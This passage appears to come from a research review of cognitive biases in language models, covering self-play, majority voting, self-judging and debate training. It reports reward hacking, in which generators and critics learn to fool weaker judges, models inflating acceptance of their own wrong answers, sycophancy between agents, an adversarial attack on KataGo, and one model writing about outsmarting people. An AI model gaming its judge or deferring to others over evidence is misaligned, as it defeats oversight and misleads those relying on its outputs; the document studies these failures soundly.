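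In a second experiment, they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model reached an answer and let it continue. They calculated how much this shortened the remaining reasoning:

reduction = (original length − length with question deleted) / (original length − length at first answer)

On the 2024 AIME problems, a 14-billion-parameter model normally wrote 10,796 tokens and reached its first answer after 5,023. With the question deleted, it wrote 7,706 tokens. The 3,090 tokens saved were 54% of those it normally wrote after its first answer. Its accuracy rose slightly, from 63.3% to 66.7%. Across all the tasks, the reduction ranged from 31% to 54%.

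Deleting the question also prevents a model from checking its work against the question, so this result alone doesn't prove that first impressions were responsible. Dang and colleagues therefore trained the model to make particular first guesses. Wrong guesses made it reason for longer, and right ones made it stop sooner. The main harm in these experiments was wasted computation, since the models usually kept the answer they reached by reasoning.

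Another error comes from learning to predict text. A cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places can be decoded by rule, so a model should decode improbable sentences as accurately as probable ones. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded 51% of probable messages but only 13% of improbable ones.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning...*, repeated the test with o1-preview, an early reasoning model. It decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable. It was far more accurate than GPT-4 on both, but the gap between them was no smaller, at 45 percentage points compared with GPT-4's 38.

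The model did better with unusual tasks than with unusual answers. Earlier models were much worse at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word than from the first, but o1-preview was almost perfect at both, though it used far more thinking tokens on the second-letter version. On harder sorting problems, however, it was more accurate at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse alphabetical order.

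McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The model may favour probable text whenever it writes, including in its chain of thought, or it may favour reasoning that leads to plausible-sounding answers. Training against an answer key would penalise either tendency when it produced a wrong answer, but only on problems whose right answers look improbable. The test dates from 2024, so the gap may well be smaller in current models.

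### Telling a model to avoid a bias

A developer can also try to reduce bias with an instruction, which requires no training. *CogBias* reports that the effectiveness of this approach varied widely by type of bias in GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, none of which is a reasoning model.

| Kind of bias | Measure | Effect of the instruction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment, such as anchoring and sunk costs | Accuracy | −4.4 |
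| Order of items in a comparison | Accuracy | −1.1 |
| Social stereotypes | Accuracy | +5.9 |
| Preference for the first answer option | Independence from position | +40.5 |

The benchmark calculates each effect as the score under neutral instructions minus the score under biased ones, so part of the large gain for option order could come from biased instructions making the preference worse. A model also gets full marks on the position measure if it picks the first option half the time, although chance would be 36.8%, and picking at the chance rate would score only 0.74 out of 1.

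Knipper and colleagues also got mixed results when they added detail to their prompts. Explicit directions and requests for objective, accurate answers raised resistance to availability bias from 0.72 to 0.87. But resistance to overattribution fell from 0.67 to 0.59 after the first additional details, perhaps because those details drew attention to the misleading part of the scenario.

In Huang and colleagues' tests, general advice to be careful raised the share of questions on which the models showed anchoring, from 34.7% to 36.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 40% to 43% in Qwen2.5-7B. Making the model set out a standard for judging the question before answering lowered Llama's share to 24.7% but barely changed Qwen's, at 40.8%.

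Instructions to counter the anchor have also had limited success. Kraishan told models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five questions, but only by an average of 0.015 from 0.163, and with so few questions the drop could be chance. Lou and Sun told GPT-4o to ignore the forecast in the Ottawa question, but its answers still differed by 15.6 degrees depending on which forecast it saw. Showing GPT-4 both forecasts worked better. It answered 68.5°F on average, close to the 68°F it gave with neither, because the two anchors shifted its answers in opposite directions. But on questions where both anchors were on the same side of its original estimate, its answers still moved towards them.

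## What does self-play remove, and what new errors does it create?

Self-play in a game needs neither human examples nor an answer key, because the rules determine who has won. Go is the clearest test of what self-play removes, because DeepMind built one program that first learned from human games and another that did not.

AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from thousands of games by human amateurs and professionals before it improved through self-play (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017). AlphaGo Zero was given only the rules and began with random moves.

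### How search corrects a habit

AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of who will win. Before playing, the program runs a search that explores possible continuations, 1,600 times per move in its first training run. According to Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, each step of the search picks the move with the highest value of:

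Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Here Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the network assigned to it, and c is a constant. The search therefore starts with moves to which the network assigned high probability, then shifts towards those with better average results.

Each move's share of the search visits becomes the network's next training target. Suppose the network gives a conventional move a probability of 60% and an unusual one 10% (the numbers are invented). If the search visits the conventional move 200 times out of 1,600 and the unusual one 1,200 times, their targets are 12.5% and 75%. Training shifts the network's move probabilities towards these targets and its forecast towards the actual winner. The improved network then guides the next search.

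After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go, including five common joseki, the standard sequences of moves in a corner. After 47 hours of training, the joseki it played most often was one that is also common among professionals, but it later switched to a previously unknown variation. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only late in training.

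A joseki is a convention, not a cognitive bias, but the result shows that self-play can drop a human habit when it finds something better. It is less clear whether starting from human games would have held the program back. After a longer training run, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games. It also used hand-designed features, so the match does not isolate the effect of starting from human games.

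### A weakness that amateurs can see

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports a serious weakness in KataGo, a self-play program that many professionals use to analyse their games. The researchers trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This opponent lost to human amateurs but won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, even though KataGo was searching enough to be far stronger than any person.

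The attack draws KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. More search helped a little, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with 10 million search visits per move, which would take more than an hour on a good home computer.

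One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack from game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the attack was already under way. A network from May 2023 won all 50 test games against the original attacker. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games.

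In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair and two others. For the second, they alternated nine times between training a new attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, the design behind language models, in case the old type had caused the problem. The table shows how often ring attacks succeeded.

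| Program under attack | Search visits per move | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in May 2024, after practice from ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs made attacks harder, but none stopped every attack. One new attacker beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 visits per move but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that needed no ring and led KataGo to give away two stones for nothing.

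KataGo has since adopted transformers too. AI Sensei, in *Transformers are here*, reports that the strongest new network makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but does not mention ring attacks. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so it is unclear how vulnerable current versions are.

### Why copies don't expose each other's mistakes

An idealised form of self-play converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But real programs train on only a tiny fraction of Go's roughly 10¹⁷² positions, the ones that arise when they play copies of themselves. If neither copy detects that a ring of stones is vulnerable, neither is likely to steer the game towards one.

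A rare mistake also has little effect on training. AlphaGo Zero adopted a new network only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the previous best. If a blunder arose in one self-play game in 100,000 (an invented figure), fixing it would raise the win rate by at most 0.001 percentage points, far too little to detect in 400 games.

The search can overlook a move for a similar reason. With c = 1 and 1,600 total visits, an untried move that the network gives a probability of 0.1 gets a bonus of 4, while one with a probability of 0.001 gets 0.04. Results range from −1 to +1, so a bonus of 0.04 may be too small for the search ever to try the second move. AlphaGo Zero added random noise at the start of each search to reduce this problem.

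Lack of practice can't be the whole explanation, because KataGo practised ring positions and still lost to variations that people find no harder. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, since the vulnerable programs all trained that way, but they don't rule out a more general weakness of neural networks.

Other games offer some support for more varied practice. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) reports experiments with small card games in which players also had to cross a grid to make their choices. Ordinary self-play often failed to learn to reach some squares, and starting games from other positions made players less exploitable. However, at its strongest setting, the method made players more exploitable in a game designed as a counterexample.

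*Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compares programs trained to play another card game. The program that played nearly 60% of its late training games against fixed opponents did best against four outside opponents, including two language models. But it finished near the bottom in a playoff against the other trained programs, so testing the programs only against each other would have hidden its advantage.

### Language models start from human text

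Self-play for language models is more like AlphaGo's than AlphaGo Zero's, because the model has already learned from human text. The model also usually writes its own practice questions, so its pretraining influences what it practises.

Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, asked several models to write 1,000 questions each without examples. The models covered markedly different topics. GPT-5.5 scored 11.1 and DeepSeek-V4 12.0 on a measure of the effective number of distinct kinds of question. Drawing on a whole set of example tasks raised the score to 29.1. A model that overlooks base rates might similarly write few questions in which they matter, so self-play would rarely penalise the mistake.

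Which errors self-play can correct also depends on what decides the reward. In SPIRAL, a method Liu and others introduced in 2025, a model plays simple two-player games, such as a three-card version of poker, against a copy of itself, and the rules of the game decide the reward. Training on this poker game alone improved a small model's scores on mathematics tests. When the researchers did not keep a separate average reward for each player's role, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning.

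In Absolute Zero, which Zhao and others introduced the same year, the model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or reconstruct the program from examples. It also earns a reward for setting tasks that it solves only some of the time. If it solves a task in two of eight attempts, it earns 1 − 2/8 = 0.75 for setting that task, but it earns nothing for setting a task it always or never solves.

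Absolute Zero made models better at programming and mathematics without any human-written problem set. A Llama model trained this way wrote a disturbing passage about outsmarting people and other machines. Running the code is a reliable check on the output, but it doesn't show whether the model has set itself tasks that would expose a bias.

### When a model learns from its own majority

R-Zero has no outside check on its answers. One copy of a model writes questions, and another answers each one many times. The second copy learns to give its own most common answer, while the first gets the most reward for questions on which the answers are about evenly split. R-Zero improved mathematics scores, but as the questions grew harder, the most common answer was right less often. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, point out that relying on majority votes also limits R-Zero to closed-ended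 questions.

The cab problem shows how voting can strengthen a shared mistake. Suppose a model gives the usual human answer, 80%, in half of its attempts, the correct answer, 41%, in three out of ten, and other answers in the rest (these frequencies are invented). Voting rewards the most common answer, so attempts that give 80% get a reward of 1 and all others get 0. The average reward is 0.5, so the advantage, which is the reward minus the average, is +0.5 for the mistake and −0.5 for the correct answer. With an answer key, the average would be 0.3, and the advantages would be −0.3 for the mistake and +0.7 for the correct answer.

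The table shows the model over three updates. The assumption is that each update multiplies an answer's probability by e raised to the power of the answer's advantage, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

| | Start | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rewarding the majority answer** | | | | |
| Mistaken answer | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Correct answer | 30% | 16% | 7% | 3% |
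| **Using an answer key** | | | | |
| Mistaken answer | 50% | 33% | 17% | 7% |
| Correct answer | 30% | 54% | 76% | 90% |

If the correct answer had been the most common one at the start, voting would have strengthened that instead.

Even when voting helps, the gains may not last. Yu, Mou and colleagues describe two mathematics models that trained on answers they had labelled themselves. By the third round, the smaller model's average score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and the larger model's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds added little or lowered the scores, which the researchers suggest happened because wrong labels had accumulated.

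Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, used a model's agreement with itself to teach it which tasks it can do. The model invents a task and judges eight times whether it could complete it. Its reward is the share of judgements that match the majority. After 30 rounds, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 56.1 to 63.1 on a separate test of telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

During training, the models also reached agreement in ways that taught them nothing. They generated tasks that were too simple or needlessly complex, and certain words made agreement more likely. For example, asking a text-only model to generate an image reliably produces agreement that it can't. Kale and Dhami had to filter out such tasks.

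### When a model judges itself

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small model answered school mathematics problems in a format that left no room for reasoning. It then judged its own answers without an answer key, and training favoured the answers it accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

Other models also accepted the new mistakes more often. After one round of training, a Llama judge accepted 57% of the wrong answers, up from 48%, and a Gemma judge accepted 92%, up from 76%. Even when the original model, Llama and Gemma all had to agree, 55% of the wrong answers got through. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, this inflation disappeared and accuracy rose slightly.

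Much of the problem came from a form of anchoring. A judge that could see the proposed answer accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, even when told to work out its own. When it had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted only 1.2%. Using verdicts made this second way as the reward prevented the problem from developing.

A judge that commits to its own answer first can still accept a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake. That was rare on school mathematics, but it would be common where the judge and the model share a bias.

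### When a preference model decides

In Language Self-Play, a reward model scores the answers. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, had one model take turns as Challenger, which writes requests, and Solver, which answers each of them several times. The Solver learns to raise its score, and the Challenger learns to write requests that lower it:

Challenger's advantage = average score over all requests − average score on this request

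In an invented example, three requests receive average scores of 2, 5 and 8. The overall average is 5, so the Challenger's advantages are +3, 0 and −3.

Training Llama-3.2-3B this way gave it a 40.6% win rate against the original model, with GPT-4o as the judge. Ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing dataset gave 40.9%. The original model would score about 33% against itself, because wins, ties and losses would be equally likely. Adding self-play after the ordinary training raised the win rate to 43.1%, but performance on typical chatbot requests got worse.

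In some earlier runs, the game degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the Solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not that helped. Kuba and colleagues reduced this problem by having the original model grade the quality of each exchange and adding the grade to both players' rewards. They acknowledge that the reward model's judgement limits how good the trained model can become. If the reward model has learned a bias from human raters, self-play gives the Solver more opportunities to exploit it.

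Such biases often mislead judges. Yu, Mou and colleagues tested models on 150 comparisons designed so that an answer's length, formatting or tone could mislead them. GPT-5.1 chose the better answer 54% of the time, close to chance, and 75% of the time when given a written list of criteria.

*G-Zero* uses neither judges nor votes. One model writes a question and a hint, and a second model answers the question with and without the hint. The first model is rewarded more when the hint makes the second model's unhinted answer less probable, and the second learns to prefer its hinted answer. This raised scores on one mathematics competition by up to 5.2 points. But an irrelevant anchor can also change an answer, and the reward measures only how much the answer changes. Huang and colleagues' theoretical guarantee therefore requires the hinted answer to be better than the unhinted one most of the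 time.

### Missing tests of cognitive bias

None of these language-model studies tested anchoring, framing or base-rate neglect before and after self-play. They mostly measured mathematics, programming, general reasoning or instruction following. *KnowRL* comes closest to testing a human bias, since a model that misjudges which questions it can answer is often overconfident, but its test does not separate overconfidence from excessive caution.

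A direct experiment would be to train copies of one model with different sources of reward, then give the copies and the original the same paired bias tests. Base-rate problems would show whether reward from a code executor corrects a mistake that reward from majority voting strengthens. Anchoring questions with no right answer would show whether any improvement carries over to judgements that the executor cannot check.

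## Does debate correct biased judgement?

Researchers use the word "debate" for two different procedures. In deliberation among models, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, while their weights stay the same. In debate training, models argue in front of a judge, and the judge's verdict is the reward used to update their weights. Deliberation can correct an error only if the models recognise a better answer when they read one, and debate training can do so only if the judge recognises it.

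### Why exchanging answers need not help

Most deliberation systems end with a majority vote, so an improvement over a single model could come from the discussion or from the vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two. In their mathematical model, each participating model, or agent, gives every possible answer a number of points. It then picks an answer at random in proportion to the points. In each round, the agent reads everyone's latest answers, including its own, and adds one point to an answer each time it appears. If the agent has R points for the right answer out of a total of S, and c of the n answers it reads are right, its new probability of answering correctly is:

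p' = (R + c) / (S + n)

Suppose five identical agents each start with 3 points for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. On average, three of the five answers they read will be right, which keeps the probability at (3 + 3) / (5 + 5) = 0.6. If all five happen to be right, the probability rises to 0.8, and if only one is right, it falls to 0.4. These changes cancel out on average, however many rounds there are.

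Choi and colleagues proved that this holds whenever the answers an agent reads are, on average, as likely to be right as its own. Their agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so the theorem applies when arguments make no difference.

Voting can improve accuracy. If five agents answer independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68% of the time. Choi and colleagues also proved that a vote among enough agents is almost certain to be right if the right answer is more probable than any other single answer.

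With two possible answers and three independent voters, the majority is right with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = p + p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The right-hand side is Boyd and Richerson's formula for conformist transmission with D = 1, where each learner follows the majority of three people. A vote among three models therefore has the same effect as one generation of fully conformist copying. It makes an error rarer if fewer than half of the answers contain it and more common if more than half do. The table shows how often a vote between two answers is right.

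| Chance that each model is right | 3 voters | 5 voters | 11 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 16% | 8% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |

Choi and colleagues compared voting and discussion on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and human preferences between chatbot replies. Each group had five copies of the same model. The table gives average accuracy for the version in which every agent read all the others' answers.

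| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote among five, no discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of discussion, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of discussion, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The vote without discussion did best on average for both models. Discussion can make a final vote less useful even if it leaves each agent's accuracy unchanged, because agents who have read the same answers tend to make the same mistakes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, express this as an effective number of voters:

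effective voters = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' answers. When ρ = 0.5, five agents are equivalent to only about 1.7 independent voters.

Convergence can't explain all of the losses. On arithmetic, Qwen scored 81% with one agent, 99% with a vote and 67% after three rounds of discussion. If the agents had only come to agree, without becoming less accurate, the final vote would still have scored about 81%. Here, reading other answers seems to have made the agents less accurate.

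### What lets discussion improve on a vote

Discussion has the most to offer when a minority of agents is right. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, break down its advantage over a vote as follows:

gain = H × R − V × L + N × I

H is the share of questions on which the initial vote is wrong but at least one agent is right, and R is the fraction of those that the group gets right after discussion. V is the share on which the initial vote is right, and L is the fraction of those that the group gets wrong after discussion. N is the share on which no agent is right at first, and I is the fraction of those that the group gets right after discussion.

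As an invented example, let H be 10%, V 75% and N 15%. If discussion corrects 40% of the H cases, turns 4% of the V cases wrong and solves 4% of the N cases, accuracy rises by 4.0 − 3.0 + 0.6 = 1.6 percentage points. If it turns 8% of the V cases wrong instead, accuracy falls by 1.4 points. Because the vote is usually right, even a small tendency to abandon correct answers can cancel out the gains from recovering correct minority answers.

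In one test, four slightly altered copies of Qwen3-4B discussed 300 questions from a range of academic subjects. The majority was right on 72.3% of questions before the discussion and 76.3% after five rounds. But the share of questions on which at least one copy was right fell from 84.0% to 76.3%. The discussion led the majority to adopt some correct minority answers, but it eliminated others.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether agents respond to reasons or only to the number of agents giving an answer. They showed an agent correct and incorrect reasoning of equal length, with every mention of the final answer removed. The agent favoured the right answer more after correct reasoning than after incorrect reasoning, for both models and both sets of questions they tried. Real models can therefore respond to the content of reasoning, unlike the agents in the neutrality theorem, which only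 count answers.

On the main benchmarks, ordinary discussion among copies of Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for a vote among 20 answers. Of that 3.2-point advantage, 2.5 points came from one set of 60 questions about morality, on which accuracy rose from 30% to 50%.

#### Confidence

Agents can also give more weight to more confident answers. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had each agent state its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. They proved that if agents add points to each answer in proportion to the confidence behind it, and confident answers are more often right, the expected probability of a right answer rises from round to round.

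Suppose three agents give a wrong answer with a confidence of 3 each, and two give the right answer with a confidence of 8 each. A simple count favours the wrong answer by 3 to 2, but weighting each vote by confidence favours the right one by 16 to 9. If the confidence levels were swapped, weighting would widen the wrong answer's lead to 24 to 6. This matters for cognitive biases because agents may be highly confident in a tempting mistake.

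Models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach agents to state confidence that matches their accuracy and to use each other's confidence. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions not used in training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 35.2% with this method and 29.0% with a vote. Without the reward for accurate confidence, a version that began with more varied answers and learned to choose the best one scored 35.0%, so much of the gain may have come from training against an answer key and from the varied answers.

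Showing agents each other's confidence seems to do little without such training. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) found that it had no statistically significant effect on accuracy when agents solved logic puzzles.

#### Diversity

Copies of one model often give the same answer, which leaves them nothing to discuss. Zhu and colleagues drew ten answers instead of five and started the discussion with the five that differed most. The share of questions with at least one right answer among the starting five rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. Drawing extra answers would have raised this share anyway, but the selection kept rare answers that would lose a vote. This method was more accurate than a vote on most benchmarks, but about two points less accurate on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

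Diversity in the agents' initial answers changes what they have to discuss but not how they weigh it. In ordinary discussions, Zhu and colleagues found a very weak correlation between the variety of initial answers and the gain from discussion (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama).

In Choi and colleagues' tests, giving copies of a model different roles had mixed effects. On medical questions, agents with roles such as doctor and psychologist scored 84.2% after two rounds of discussion and 82.4% with a vote. On school mathematics, agents with roles such as programmer and economist scored at most 89.0% after discussion and 93.7% with a vote.

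#### Trained critique

Liu and colleagues add a third ingredient to the points model. After reading the other answers, an agent checks the arguments privately and adds points according to what it finds. If the private check gives the right answer more than its current share of the points, the excess, δ, raises the expected probability of answering correctly:

expected rise = δ / (S + m + n)

S is the agent's current point total, m is the number of points the check adds, and n is the number of answers the agent reads, each worth one point.

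Suppose an agent has 10 points, 4 of them for the right answer, reads five answers, and adds 2 points after its own check. A check that followed its existing belief would add 0.8 of those 2 points to the right answer. If the check adds 1.4 on average, δ is 0.6, and the expected probability of the right answer rises by 0.6/17, or 3.5 percentage points. The agent starts the next round with 17 points, so the same δ adds only 0.6/24, or 2.5 percentage points. Later rounds therefore help less, while the agents' answers become more alike and the final vote becomes less useful.

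To train this skill, Liu and colleagues had a model answer a mathematics problem several times, showed it two of its conflicting solutions, and rewarded it if its next answer matched the answer key. Qwen3-8B trained with ordinary RLVR scored 54.2% on four mathematics benchmarks by voting and 53.6% after a round of discussion. With the new training, it scored 56.7% by voting and 61.6% after discussion. On most of the benchmarks, accuracy rose over the first rounds of discussion and then declined.

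#### Errors that an argument can expose

Discussion worked best in an experiment where agents could use logic to check each other's claims. Wu and colleagues used puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. Three agents worked out each character's role from the characters' statements, discussing one character at a time. They solved 17.3% of four-character puzzles by voting on their initial answers and 69.3% by voting after discussion. With eight characters, the figures were 3.3% and 36.0%.

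The discussion also gave the agents many more chances to reason, which may explain part of this increase. A stronger model settled ties, but that does not explain the whole gain, because the individual agents improved too, from 35.3% to 77.1% on the four-character puzzles.

Even here, agents rarely overcame a wrong majority. When most of the group was wrong about a character, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up with the right answer 34.4% of the time, GPT-5 mini 30.0% and the weakest model 3.6%. When the majority was right, every model ended up right more than 97% of the time. Yet overturning a wrong majority was the change most strongly associated with solving a puzzle.

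### How discussion distorts judgement

Language models can be sycophantic towards each other as well as towards users. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) showed each agent its own previous answer and that of one other agent, labelled by source. When the two disagreed on medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B adopted the other agent's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2% of the time. Both agents were copies of the same model, so neither answer was more likely to be right on average. Without the labels, the model adopted the other agent's answer 51.2% of the time and kept its own 48.8% of the time.

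They tested five models on four benchmarks. The labels pushed agents towards the other agent's answer in 18 of the 20 combinations and towards their own in two, both involving Mistral-7B. Removing the labels did more to stop agents from abandoning right answers than to stop them from correcting wrong ones. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, the rate at which agents gave up a right answer for a wrong one fell by 64.3%, while the correction rate fell by 14.9%.

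The order in which agents speak also matters. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one speak in turn for four rounds. They tested ten combinations of models on four benchmarks, and within each combination they changed only whether the stronger model spoke first or last.

| Measure | Stronger model first | Stronger model last |
|---|---|---|
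| Disagreements settled in favour of the stronger model's original answer | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| Accuracy of the group | 68.8% | 66.4% |

The effect resembles anchoring, although another model's answer is some evidence, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune. But the order of speaking is not evidence of which answer is right. In either order, the groups still did better than the stronger model alone, which averaged 62.3%.

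Xu and colleagues partly offset the disadvantage of speaking last by telling the stronger model to be less agreeable. It then prevailed more often, and the group's accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points. Also telling the weaker models to be more agreeable gave the stronger model still more influence but lowered accuracy slightly, perhaps because the group lost useful contributions from the weaker models.

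The direction of an order effect depends on how the discussion works. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and others in which agents read a set of independently written opinions, and the later opinions had more influence.

Discussion can also put social pressure on a model that would answer well alone. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *When Debate Amplifies Risk* that signs of majority support, authority or confidence could lead groups of models to accept unsafe advice that the same models rejected individually on the same evidence.

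### Training models to win a debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate training in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Their central claim was that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A false answer may rest on a long argument that the judge cannot check in full, but an opponent needs to expose only one bad step. If so, honest answers should win more often, and training should make them more common.

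The claim can fail if false objections are as persuasive as real ones. The table gives invented probabilities that a judge accepts each of two answers to a question, one right and one wrong but tempting.

| Situation | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 60% | 75% |
| Critic finds real errors | 55% | 30% |
| Critic's false objections work equally well | 24% | 30% |

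Without a critic, the wrong answer earns more reward, so training makes it more common. A critic that finds real errors reverses this. In the last row, the critic wins most debates, but the wrong answer still earns more than the right one. A critic therefore helps only if its objections lower the reward for wrong answers considerably more than for right ones.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate training on difficult mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which another AI model supplies the feedback. One model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote a solution as the generator and argued that the solution was wrong as the critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the solution and the critique and decided whether the final answer was correct.

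The judge voted eight times on each debate. If six votes favoured the generator, the generator earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model played both roles and was trained on both rewards, while the judge's weights stayed fixed. On its own, the judge could solve about 67% of the problems, and the trained model soon overtook it. The researchers used an answer key only to measure progress, except in a comparison run where the reward was based on the true answers.

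| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers instead of a judge | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key (2.1 of 4.7 points). It made a larger difference after accuracy peaked, keeping accuracy near that peak through much more training. Without a critic, the generator learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

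This stability is useful when there is no answer key, because developers could not tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop. However, debate training also used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch of examples trained the generator. Slower training may explain some of the delay in reward hacking.

Kenton and colleagues measured how well the judge's verdicts separated correct solutions from incorrect ones, rather than how often they were right. If 75% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 75% of the time without distinguishing between them at all. Without a critic, the verdicts became steadily less informative as the generator learned to exploit the judge. Adding a critic kept them informative for much longer. An even weaker judge led to faster reward hacking, but letting the generator reply to the critic made up for this.

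The benefit depended on word limits. In early runs without them, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but also left the critic less room to explain a real error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. A critic that wins nearly every debate is also winning against correct solutions, which counts against a simple reading of Irving and others' claim.

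Wells and others, in an experiment also from 2026, got a less encouraging result from a similar design. According to Kenton and colleagues, the generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with false objections, and reward hacking got worse. Accuracy can evidently rise, at least for a time, while the judge deteriorates. Wells and others trained a Qwen3 model on easier mathematics problems, most of which it could already solve. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and others weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The two experiments also differed in their models and training methods, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

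### Human and AI judges

Evidence on whether debate helps judges is mixed even without training. Kenton and colleagues review experiments by Parrish and others in which people debated questions about long texts before human judges, but did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. A later study by Michael and others found that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did.

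Results with AI debaters depend partly on what the judge can see. Khan and others found that debate helped when the debaters had information the judge lacked. Kenton and others found less consistent results when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Elasky and others found in 2026 that, without training, a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A critic with the same blind spot as the judge would not meet this condition.

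Human judges may be more capable than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on some questions, but they may share the confirmation bias that Recchia and colleagues found in people checking an AI system's answers.

### Whose bias sets the limit?

None of these experiments measured anchoring, framing or base-rate neglect before and after a debate. They mostly used tasks in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, so they give only indirect evidence about cognitive biases.

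The Linda problem is a promising case for both group deliberation and debate training because the correction is short. Every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. In deliberation, one agent that points this out could persuade a majority that had chosen the wrong answer, whereas in a vote it would be outvoted. In debate training, the critic could make the same point to the judge. Both procedures would fail if the other agents or the judge found Linda's description more convincing than the logic, and deliberation would also fail if no agent raised the point.

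Anchoring on a question with no right answer is harder to correct. If a prompt contains an irrelevant high number, it may raise every agent's estimate. The agents could then agree closely on an estimate that is too high, and no dissenting answer would expose the error. Using agents that had not seen the number would help, because it would not have affected their estimates.

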